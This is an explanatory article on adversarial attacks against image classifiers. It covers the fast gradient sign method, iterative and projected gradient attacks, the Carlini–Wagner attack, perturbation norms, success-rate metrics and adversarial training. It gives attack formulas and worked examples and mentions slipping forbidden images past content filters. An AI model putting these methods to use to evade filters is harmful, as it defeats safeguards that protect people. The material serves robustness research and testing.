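# Adversarial images and adversarial patches: from the fast gradient sign method to PatchAttack and image generators

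## What an adversarial image is and how attacks are measured

In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues photographed a banana on a table. VGG16, a neural network for image recognition, labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. They then put a printed sticker on the table, and VGG16 labelled the new photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence.

The second photograph is an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered to make a model get it wrong. The sticker is easy to see, but many adversarial images differ so little from the original that a person notices no change. Researchers have known since 2013 that neural networks for image recognition fail in this way. They study the failure partly because someone may exploit it, for instance to get a forbidden picture past a content filter. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues,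 2019) adds that attacks are also useful for testing. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, whereas a search aimed at failures may find one quickly.

### From pixels to a wrong answer

A digital image is a list of numbers. A greyscale image has one number per pixel, from 0 for black to 255 for white, and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. Many papers divide these numbers by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1.

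Most experiments in this field use one of three collections of labelled images. MNIST holds greyscale handwritten digits, 28 pixels on a side, so each image is a list of 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images in ten classes of animals and vehicles, each 32 pixels on a side, or 3,072 numbers. ImageNet holds about 14 million photographs, but researchers mostly use a contest subset with 1,000 classes. At a common input size of 224 by 224 pixels, each photograph is 150,528 numbers.

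A classifier is a function that takes such a list and returns one score for each class. A formula called softmax turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_m$ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_m}}$$

The class with the largest $p_i$ becomes the label, and that $p_i$ is the "confidence" in the banana example. Softmax does not guarantee that answers given with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time.

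Training a classifier requires a measure of how wrong its answer is, called the loss. This is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. For the plain banana photograph, the loss is −ln 0.97, or about 0.03. With the sticker on the table, the classifier gives "toaster" 99%, so "banana" gets at most 1% and the loss is at least 4.6.

The loss depends on the pixels and on the network's weights, the millions of adjustable values inside it. Its gradient is a list of slopes, one for each pixel value and weight, that give how fast the loss rises as that number increases. Training computes the slopes for the weights and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An attack keeps the weights fixed and computes the slopes for the pixels instead. If the slope at one pixel is 0.02 per brightness level, brightening that pixel by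 one level raises the loss by only about 0.02, but an attack can change all 150,528 values in an ImageNet photograph at once. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, can compute the slopes for both weights and pixels, so anyone who can train a network can use the same algorithm to attack it.

Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, lecture notes from MIT, write the two problems in matching form. With $\theta$ for the weights, $x$ for the image and $y$ for its correct label, training solves

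$$\min_{\theta} \ \text{loss}(\theta, x, y)$$

and an attack solves

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ \text{loss}(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation, the change the attacker adds to the image, and $\Delta$ is the set of allowed changes. To get one particular wrong answer, the attacker instead minimises the loss computed as if that answer were correct. The allowed changes must be limited because otherwise the attacker could replace the banana with a photograph of a toaster, and "toaster" would then be the correct answer.

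### How large is a change?

The usual limits on a perturbation use three measures of its size, called norms. If a greyscale image of four pixels changes from (100, 150, 200, 50) to (103, 150, 196, 50), the perturbation is (3, 0, −4, 0).

The L0 size is the number of pixels that changed, here 2. The L2 size is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, here √(9 + 0 + 16 + 0) = 5. The L∞ size is the largest change to any single value, here 4. On the 0-to-1 scale, the L2 size is 5/255 and the L∞ size is 4/255, while L0 is still 2. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count a pixel once in L0 even if more than one of its three colour values changed.

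The norms can rank the same changes differently, as two more perturbations of the four pixels show:

| Perturbation | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, −4, 0) | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| (8, −8, 8, 8) | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| (0, 0, 16, 0) | 1 | 16 | 16 |

The changes in the last two rows have the same L2 norm. An L∞ limit of 8 allows the change spread over all four pixels but not the one concentrated in a single pixel, while an L0 limit of 1 allows only the concentrated change.

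The largest change an attack is allowed to make is called the budget, written ε. A very common one for colour images is an L∞ budget of 8/255, which lets each pixel's red, green and blue values each go up or down by at most 8 of their 256 levels, about 3% of the range. A mid-grey value of 128 can end up anywhere from 120 to 136. Since every value may change at once, the total change can still be large. On a 224-by-224 photograph, its L2 size can reach about 12, as much as switching 148 of the values from 0 to 1.

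Whether a person can see a change of 8 levels depends on the picture and on how closely they look. In examples from *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015), perturbations spread evenly over the image became visible at about 15 levels. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, point out that an L∞ limit does not stop people from detecting a change. They showed people two altered versions of one photograph, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. With L∞ limits between 2 and 16 levels, people's choices matched the networks' ratings slightly more often than chance, and the bias grew with the limit. Papers often call adversarial changes "imperceptible", which is therefore best taken to mean that the picture still plainly shows what it showed before.

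A budget also has to be judged against its dataset. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which introduced a one-step attack called the fast gradient sign method, allowed a change of 0.25 on MNIST, or about 64 levels. The paper's justification was that an MNIST pixel is in effect either ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits easily. The same budget would produce obvious changes in a photograph.

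Norms are a poor measure of how different two images look to people. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of a slight shift or rotation, which people hardly notice but which can produce a large distance. If a striped row of four pixels with values 0, 255, 0, 255 shifts by one place, it becomes 255, 0, 255, 0, and every pixel has changed by the maximum. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) found in a behavioural study that no pixel p-norm fits human perception, although 27 of the 32 well-known papers it surveyed used one.

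One possible replacement for pixel norms compares the activity that two images produce inside a neural network. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) tested one such distance, LPIPS, on seven types of perturbation and found that it correlated well with people's judgements. The 2019 study had also tested a network-based measure and rejected it along with the pixel norms. The two results are compatible, since a measure can correlate with human judgement on average and still be wrong about which particular changes people will notice.

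Researchers still use these norms mostly because they are exact and easy to compute. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that norm limits are a poor match for real threats, but argue that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. But a model that withstands every change within 8/255 may still be fooled by a sticker.

### What the attacker knows and wants

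Besides the budget, an experiment has to fix how much the attacker knows about the model. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a white-box attacker as one who knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can therefore compute the gradient directly. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the model's internals and typically submits images to it and looks at the outputs. Each submission is called a query. NIST uses "grey-box" for cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the network's design but not its weights.

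Black-box access varies in how much of the model's output the attacker sees. If the service returns confidence scores, the attacker can see from a drop from 97% to 96% that the last change helped. If it returns only the label, the attacker sees "banana" until the label changes, so the search needs many more queries. An attacker can also avoid queries while building the attack by using a surrogate, an open model to which they have full access, and hoping that the result transfers, meaning that it also fools the closed model.

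White-box tests are meant to establish the worst case, though they can look artificial because few outsiders have the weights of a commercial system. Carlini and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a defence should hold even when the attacker knows exactly how it works, because designs leak.

Attack results also depend on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, which on ImageNet means any of 999, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen label. With only two classes, the two goals are the same. The choice of target also affects the result, since some wrong classes are much easier to reach than others. Carlini and Wagner therefore report results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target.

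Attacks also differ in the shape of the change. Attackers who want to escape notice make a small change across the whole image, under an L∞ or L2 budget. Those who do not mind being noticed can make an adversarial patch, which covers a small area but may set the pixels there to any value. Either kind of change can be made for one image or be universal, made once and then used on any image. Brown and colleagues' toaster sticker was a targeted, universal patch, made with white-box access to VGG16 and four other networks.

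### Attack success rate

The most common measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of attacked images on which the attacker reaches the goal. The definition hides a decision about which images to count. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on radar-image classifiers, counts only those that the model classified correctly beforehand:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{images classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it}}{\text{images classified correctly before the attack}}$$

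*Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* (2021) drops the condition and defines untargeted success as the probability that an attacked image receives a wrong label, however the classifier labeled it before the attack.

Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 images correctly, and an attack makes it misclassify 400 of those 800. The stricter definition counts only images the model originally classified correctly, so the success rate is 400/800, or 50%. The looser definition also includes the 200 images the model already had wrong. If they stay wrong, the rate rises to 600/1,000, or 60%, although the attack caused no additional errors. An attack that left every image unchanged would score 0% by the stricter definition and 20% by the looser one.

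Real baseline error rates are similar. In *Adversarial-Aware Deep Learning System* (2023), a network called ResNet-34 misclassified 22.54% of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-100, a 100-class dataset related to CIFAR-10, before any attack.

The looser definition also distorts comparisons between defences. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) avoids this by counting only images that were classified correctly before the attack. Suppose a defence lowers the model's accuracy on unaltered images from 80% to 60%, and the attack still flips half of the correctly classified ones. The stricter rate stays at 50%, but the looser rate rises from 60% to 70%, which makes the attack look stronger. Success rates for targeted attacks should likewise exclude images that already receive the target label, since these would count as successes without any attack.

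Papers on defences usually report accuracy instead. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. In the first invented example, they are 80% and 40%. Both are percentages of all 1,000 images, so a robust accuracy of 40% does not imply a success rate of 60% by the stricter definition.

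These figures mean little without the budget, because any attack should succeed with a large enough one. For example, an attacker who may turn every image into the same flat grey reduces the model to guessing. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting success against budget until the curve reaches 100%. Some attacks have no fixed budget and search for the smallest change that flips the label. For those attacks, the average size of that change is the informative number.

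A low success rate may also reflect a weak attack rather than a robust model. Suppose one attack fools the model on half of the test images and another fools it on the other half. Each attack has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who tries both can fool the model on every image. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise scoring each image separately and counting the model as robust on an image only if every attack tested fails on it.

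## 2013–2014: the discovery and the fast gradient sign method

Christian Szegedy, a researcher at Google, found adversarial examples in 2011 but did not publish the finding for almost two years. He told Scale AI in an interview that he had been too lazy. The finding appeared in December 2013 in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). The title is vague because the paper was originally meant to collect several odd findings. Some colleagues dropped out, and most of what remained was about adversarial examples.

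Attacks that follow a gradient already existed. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, posted online in 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, to tell 3s from 7s on 100 MNIST images. They then altered an image of a 3 by 10 grey levels at a time, up to a total of 5,000 levels over the whole image. The classifier reliably classified the result as a 7, although it looked little like one. They also attacked detectors of malicious PDF files, where small neural networks seemed much harder to fool than support vector machines. The networks' output was so flat in places that the attack had almost no gradient to follow. Szegedy and his co-authors showed that the best image-recognition networks of the day also failed, even under changes that people could hardly see.

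### The smallest change that flips the label

Szegedy and colleagues did not fix a budget. They chose a wrong label $l$ and looked for the smallest perturbation $r$ that would produce it:

$$\min_r \ \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^n$$

Here $f$ returns the classifier's label for an image of $n$ pixel values. The last condition keeps every value within the valid brightness range.

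This problem is hard to solve directly because a label has no slope. It stays "school bus" while the pixels change and then jumps. The loss does have a slope, so Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition on the label with a penalty:

$$\min_r \ c\,|r| + \text{loss}(x+r,\, l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + r \in [0,1]^n$$

The loss is low when the network gives label $l$ a high probability, and the number $c$ sets how heavily changes to the image are penalized. If $c$ is too high, the best solution leaves the image nearly unchanged, and the label does not flip. If it is too low, the label flips but the change is larger than necessary. The attack therefore solves the problem repeatedly, checking the label and adjusting $c$ each time, until it has found the smallest change that still flips the label.

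Each of these solutions comes from L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm. It compares the gradients at its last few positions to estimate how the slope is changing, so it can choose better steps than it could from the current slope alone. The "box-constrained" version also keeps the pixels between 0 and 1. The procedure would find the true minimum if the loss had a single valley, but a neural network's loss has many, so it finds a change that works, though a smaller one may exist.

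The changes were still small. Szegedy and colleagues measured distortion as the root mean square change per pixel value, $\sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2 / n}$, on the 0-to-1 scale. They attacked AlexNet, the network that had won the ImageNet contest in 2012, and made it label unrelated photographs "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, or less than 2 of the 255 brightness levels. Fooling six small MNIST classifiers took larger changes, with average distortions from 0.058 to 0.14, or 15 to 36 levels.

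Random noise reduced accuracy far less. A set of altered digits with an average distortion of 0.063 reduced accuracy to zero, while noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 16 times as large, left it at 51%. The size of the change could not explain this difference, so its direction had to matter.

The altered images also fooled other networks, although the attack fits each change to one network's weights, and a network trained from a different random start has different weights. Of the digits altered to fool a network with two layers of 200 units, 20.3% also fooled one with two layers of 100. Of those altered to fool the smaller network, 6.6% also fooled the larger one. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, larger than the changes made for either network, fooled neither.

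Szegedy and colleagues then split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. Digits altered to fool the first network also fooled the second 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for noise of about the same size. When they scaled up the same perturbations to a distortion of 0.1, the rate rose to 43%. Many of the perturbations therefore pointed in a direction that could fool both networks, even though most were too small to fool the second.

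Nobody yet had a good explanation for the effect. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)* describes a discussion of the paper in a statistics reading group at Carnegie Mellon University in November 2014. One member, David Choi, wondered whether the effect was typical of high-dimensional spaces, where most of a region's volume lies close to its surface and most images would therefore be near a class boundary. The presenter thought someone should try the attack on a support vector machine, which Biggio and colleagues had in effect already done.

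### Deriving a one-step attack

A month later Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the cause was networks behaving too much like linear models, an explanation that also relied on the number of dimensions. The usual guess had been that deep networks are extremely nonlinear, with pockets of error scattered between the training images. Researchers have since disputed how much the linear account explains, but the attack derived from it works regardless.

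A linear model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products. If $w$ is the list of weights and $\eta$ the perturbation, the new score is

$$w \cdot (x + \eta) = w \cdot x + w \cdot \eta$$

The attacker controls only the last term. Under an L∞ budget, each entry of $\eta$ may be anything from −ε to ε, and each pixel contributes separately, so the best choice is easy to find one pixel at a time. To raise the score, move a pixel up by the full ε if its weight is positive and down by the full ε if its weight is negative:

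$$\eta = \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(w)$$

The sign function turns each positive number into 1 and each negative number into −1. (The 2014 paper omits the ε from this formula but includes it in the next line.) Adding $\eta$ raises the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, or $\varepsilon m n$ for $n$ weights of average size $m$. To lower the score, the attacker subtracts $\eta$ instead.

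Take a model with four pixels and the weights (2, −1, 3, −2). It turns its score $s$ into a probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$ that the image belongs to a class, and suppose that the image does belong to it. With ε = 0.2, the attacker lowers the first and third pixels and raises the other two:

| Weight | Pixel before | Product | Pixel after | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
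| −1 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| −2 | 0.6 | −1.2 | 0.8 | −1.6 |
| **Score** | | **0.9** | | **−0.7** |

The probability falls from 0.71 to 0.33, and the model's answer flips.

A change of 0.2 is a fifth of the brightness range, so this attack would be easy to see. It is also not much better than luck, since 2 of the 16 ways to move four pixels up or down by 0.2 push the score below zero.

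Both of these facts change with more pixels. An ImageNet photograph at the usual size has 150,528 values. Suppose every weight has a size of 0.01 and ε is only 0.007. If every pixel moves in the harmful direction, the score shifts by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.007, or about 10.5. That would take a model from a score of 5, where it gives the class a probability of 99.3%, to −5.5, where the probability is 0.4%. If the pixels move up or down at random, nearly all of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of pixels. Here that shift is 0.01 × 0.007 × √150,528, or about 0.027. The two changes have the same L∞ and L2 norms, but the first has about 388 times the effect of the second. This fits what Szegedy and colleagues had seen with noise.

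A neural network is not a linear model, but close to a given image its loss $J$ behaves roughly like one:

$$J(\theta, x + \eta, y) \approx J(\theta, x, y) + \eta \cdot \nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)$$

The symbol $\nabla_x J$ stands for the gradient with respect to the pixels, which takes the place of $w$. The same reasoning then gives the fast gradient sign method, usually shortened to FGSM:

$$\eta = \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

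The attacker runs the image through the network, computes the loss for the correct label, and uses backpropagation to find how the loss changes with each pixel value. The attacker then moves each value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Most implementations then clip any value outside the legal range. The attack needs one gradient, whereas L-BFGS needs many for each value of $c$.

In the four-pixel example, the gradient of the loss is (−0.58, 0.29, −0.87, 0.58), and its signs give the changes in the table. If the slopes stayed constant, the loss would rise from 0.34 to 0.80. It actually rises to 1.10, because the slopes get steeper as the score falls. Their signs stay the same, however, because a lower score always means a higher loss. FGSM therefore finds the worst change within the budget for this kind of model, called logistic regression. In a deep network, a slope can change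 sign within a distance of ε, so FGSM may miss the worst change.

Taking the sign gives the best step only for an L∞ budget. For an L2 budget, the best step is proportional to the gradient itself, with larger changes where the weights are larger. In the example, FGSM makes a change with an L2 norm of 0.4 and lowers the score by 1.6. A change of the same L2 norm along the weights would lower it by 1.7, but it would move the third pixel by 0.28, which is over the L∞ limit. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) also describe a targeted version, which computes the gradient for the label the attacker wants the network to give and subtracts the signs instead of adding them.

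### What one step could do

In the best-known example, Goodfellow and colleagues altered a picture of a panda to fool GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. They used ε = 0.007, which is about one brightness level in the units of that network's input, and the original and altered pictures look identical. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the figure, reports that GoogLeNet classified the picture as "panda" with 57.7% confidence before the attack and "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after it.

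The two panda images would also be identical as ordinary picture files. The attack changed the 32-bit numbers that enter the network, and KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* notes that the change is too small to alter the 8-bit version of the image. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) adds that a standard PNG file cannot store it. So nobody could have fooled GoogLeNet by uploading this panda. The example was useful as evidence about the network, because Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that a sensible classifier should ignore any change too small for the image format to record.

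The test-set attacks used larger perturbations. Three of the six classifiers below use maxout networks, in which each unit computes several linear functions of its input and outputs the largest value.

| Classifier | Data | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 3s against 7s | MNIST | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| Softmax classifier with no hidden layer | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
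| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Average of 12 maxout networks | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | not given |
| Radial basis function (RBF) network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The logistic regression model misclassified only 1.6% of the unaltered digits, so the attack accounts for nearly all of its 99% error rate under attack. The CIFAR-10 perturbation budget does not translate directly into brightness levels, because Goodfellow and colleagues had rescaled the images first.

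The two linear models did worst, which supports the linear explanation. If extreme nonlinearity were the cause, they should have done best. The RBF network's results also support it. Its units respond only to images close to a stored pattern, so its score cannot keep rising as an image moves away from the data. It still got more than half of the attacked digits wrong, but with almost no confidence. However, such networks generalise poorly, and the deeper versions that Goodfellow and colleagues tried were hard to train.

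Averaging twelve networks trained from different random starts hardly helped. The group misclassified 91.1% of the digits when the attack used the gradient of the whole group, and 87.9% when it used the gradient of only one member. This suggests that adversarial examples don't come from the quirks of single networks, since averaging should have reduced their effect.

Linearity would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If different networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, a perturbation direction that fools one will fool the others, and they should give the same wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues checked this with digits that had fooled a maxout network. A softmax classifier gave the same wrong label as the maxout network for 54.6% of these digits, and for 84.6% of the ones it misclassified. For an RBF network, the figures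 were 16.0% and 54.3%. They concluded that linear behaviour accounts for a significant share of the shared mistakes, though not all of them.

They also fed the networks pure noise, which belongs to no class. A maxout network trained on MNIST gave some digit a probability above one half for 98.35% of 10,000 noise images, with an average confidence of 92.8%. The softmax classifier did so for 59.8% and the RBF network for none. On CIFAR-10, one gradient step from a noise image produced the chosen class in 75.3% of attempts on average, and in 24.7% for "airplane", the hardest class. These results are also expected if the networks behave linearly, since a linear score grows more extreme the further an input lies from the training data.

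### The first fast adversarial training

Szegedy and colleagues had already tried adding adversarial examples to the training data, but L-BFGS was too slow for extensive experiments. FGSM was fast enough to make new ones at every training step. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a mixed loss:

$$\tilde{J}(\theta, x, y) = \alpha\, J(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, J\left(\theta,\ x + \varepsilon\, \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)),\ y\right)$$

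The first term is the loss on the original image and the second is the loss on its attacked version, both computed with the correct label $y$. They set α to 0.5, which weights the two terms equally, and did not try other values. The attack changes as the weights $\theta$ change during training, so the network always trains on examples made against its current weights.

They first aimed to improve accuracy on unaltered images, and adversarial training lowered a maxout network's error on MNIST digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. They then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and used its error on attacked images to decide when to stop training. Its error on unaltered digits averaged 0.782% over five runs. Without adversarial training, the larger network's error was 1.14%, so training on attacked images was preventing it from overfitting.

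The gain against attacks was much larger. At ε = 0.25, the error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the trained network failed, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

To check whether any disturbance of the training images would have worked as well, Goodfellow and colleagues trained two more networks with random noise in place of the attack. For the first, they added or subtracted ε at random for each pixel, and the network's error rate under FGSM was 86.2%. For the second, they added a random amount between −ε and ε to each pixel, and the error rate was 90.4%. Neither network learned much resistance to the attack because random changes almost cancel out, as in the 150,528-pixel calculation, so the training images hardly ever contained a harmful change. Kurakin and colleagues later got the same result on ImageNet. At a budget of 16 levels, a network trained with random signs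 had 32.7% accuracy under FGSM, slightly less than the 36.7% of a network with no such training.

Attacks still transferred between the original network and the trained one, in both directions:

| FGSM examples made on | Error of original network | Error of adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 89.4% | 19.6% |
| Adversarially trained network | 40.9% | 17.9% |

### Why resisting one step was not enough

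In the right-hand column of that table, FGSM fooled the trained network slightly more often with the old network's gradient than with the trained network's own, even though an attacker who can see the trained network's weights should do at least as well as one who cannot. The gap is under two percentage points, but Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, cite it as an early hint that networks trained in this way remain open to attacks made on other models.

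They explain it by what the training rewards. Ideally, adversarial training would lower the loss on the worst image within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe FGSM as a single step towards that image. A network can therefore reach a low training loss in two ways. It can become robust, so that no image within the budget fools it, or its loss can curve so sharply around each training image that the gradient there no longer points towards the harmful images. In the second case, called gradient masking, the harmful images still exist but FGSM no longer finds them.

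Tramèr and colleagues exposed the misleading gradients by adding a random step to the attack. They first moved the image a short way in a random direction, out of the sharply curved region, and computed the gradient there, keeping the total change within the same budget. In one of their MNIST networks, trained on FGSM with ε = 0.3, the error rate was 2.2% under plain FGSM and 14.8% with the random step first. On ImageNet, the random step raised the error rate from 26.6% to 64.8% in a network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained against a targeted one-step attack. The random step uses no information about the network, so it should not have more than doubled the error rate unless the gradient at the original image was misleading.

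Kurakin and colleagues had meanwhile found another way for a network to score well against FGSM. Their ImageNet network, trained on FGSM images, classified 76.6% of clean images correctly, but 87.0% of images attacked with a budget of 16 levels. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, and the resulting pattern is so regular that a network can learn to infer the label from it. They call this label leaking. They also found it in the MNIST network from 2014, but for at most 79 of the 10,000 test digits, so it explains little of the fall in error rate from 89.4% to 17.9%. They advise computing the gradient with the label the network predicts, or using an attack that doesn't need the correct label.

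Attacks that take several small steps, and compute a new gradient after each, were harder to resist. Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on one-step attacks. When attacks could change each pixel by up to 16 levels, the network classified 73.9% of images correctly under the one-step attack it had trained on, but only 1.5% under a repeated version of that attack. A network with no adversarial training classified 0.7% correctly under the repeated attack.

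The problem persists because researchers still use one-step training, which takes much less computation than the alternatives. *SORA* (2026) describes how robustness to multi-step attacks can drop to zero within a few passes through the training data, while robustness to FGSM rises sharply. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded such a collapse on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. In a single pass, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5%, while the network continued to resist FGSM. Pan repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches to see what had changed. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%, while the similarity between the directions of the one-step and ten-step attacks fell from 0.82 to zero. This similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated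 ones.

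## 2016–2020: repeated steps, and attacks without access to the model

FGSM computes one gradient and moves every pixel by the full budget. An attack can instead move each pixel a little, compute the gradient again at the new image, and repeat. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, call this the basic iterative method:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \text{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\left(x_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_t, y)\right)\right)$$

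Here $\alpha$ is the size of one step. The clip function moves any value more than ε from the original back to the limit, and keeps all values within the valid brightness range. Kurakin and his co-authors used steps of one brightness level. For an ε of 8 levels they took ten steps, two more than it takes to move a pixel to the limit.

### Why many small steps beat one large one

Suppose an attack may change two pixels by up to 2 levels each, and that changes of $a$ and $b$ raise the loss by $3a + b - 2ab$. The last term makes the loss curve: raising both pixels together cancels some of the gain. At the original image the slopes are 3 and 1. Both are positive, so FGSM raises both pixels by 2, and the loss rises by 6 + 2 − 8 = 0. The attack has spent its whole budget for nothing. Steps of one level do much better:

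| Step | Slopes before the step | Change (a, b) after it | Total rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 1 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| 2 | 1 and −1 | (2, 0) | 6 |
| 3 | 3 and −3 | (2, −1) | 9 |
| 4 | 5 and −3 | (2, −2) | 12 |

After one step, the slope for the second pixel has turned negative, so the attack starts changing that pixel in the opposite direction. In the third and fourth steps, clipping keeps the first pixel at its limit of 2, and the final change is the best one allowed.

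The single step has the same weakness against real networks. On an ImageNet network called Inception v3, FGSM halved accuracy with the smallest steps, but enlarging the step to 32 levels made little difference. Carlini and Wagner searched for a step size at which FGSM would produce a randomly chosen label, and found one for 2% of ImageNet photographs. The iterative version succeeded for 99%, and the largest change to any pixel averaged under 3 levels.

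How much repeated steps help depends on the attack's goal. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues aimed for the label that the network considered least likely, with a budget of 8 levels. One step left 27.2% of images correctly classified, and ten steps left 1.8%. When the attack only pushed away from the correct label, ten steps left 26.4%, not far below the 31% to 37% that FGSM left across a range of budgets.

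### Projected gradient descent

The version that most later papers use is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry and colleagues made their standard attack. It adds a random start:

1. Add a random amount between −ε and ε to each pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the resulting image, and move each value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the image back into the budget. Under an L∞ limit, this means clipping each value as above. Under an L2 limit, it means shrinking the whole perturbation until its length is ε.
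4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

The attack increases the loss, so "descent" refers to the negative of the loss. The random start guards against gradient masking and lets the attacker run the procedure several times and keep the best result.

Projecting at every step lets the attack compensate elsewhere for what the limit removes. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, measured this for attacks that limit the sum of all changes and also cap the change to each value. Enforcing the cap throughout the attack kept the success rate up to 88 percentage points higher than clipping the finished perturbation did.

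PGD could still get stuck on a low peak of the loss. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at widely separated points, but their final losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher peaks. More steps still made the attack somewhat stronger. One of their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. When the attack could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels, the network's accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

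### The Carlini–Wagner attack

PGD fixes the budget and looks for the highest loss. Carlini and Wagner returned to the older question of the smallest change that produces a chosen label $t$, and solved

$$\min_\delta \ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

The form resembles the L-BFGS attack of 2013, but the loss is different:

$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\right)$$

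$Z$ stands for the class scores before softmax. If "banana" scores 9 and the target "toaster" scores 4, the margin is 5, and the attack has to reduce it to zero. With κ set to 0, the loss stops falling at that point, and the attack then only shrinks the perturbation. With a larger κ, the attack continues until the target leads by κ.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses on MNIST. The usual one, the negative logarithm of the target's probability, always succeeded but needed larger changes to the image than the margin loss did. Its slope is tiny near the original image and grows steeply further away, so no single value of $c$ suits the whole search. When the margin was computed on probabilities instead of scores, 26% to 56% of attacks on random targets failed.

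The constant $c$ now multiplies the loss instead of the size of the change, so increasing it has the opposite effect from increasing it in the L-BFGS attack. The smallest $c$ that still produces the label usually works best, and the attack finds it by binary search. To compare losses, Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of this search, with 10,000 optimisation steps in each.

The attack writes each pixel value as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)$ and optimises $w$. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, any $w$ gives a valid pixel value. At the end, the attack rounds every value to a whole brightness level. If the image then loses its target label, the attack adjusts values one at a time until the label returns. The result can therefore be saved as an ordinary image file, unlike the panda of 2014. On ImageNet, a version of the attack for the L∞ norm succeeded for every randomly chosen target label, and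 the largest change in each image averaged about 1.5 levels.

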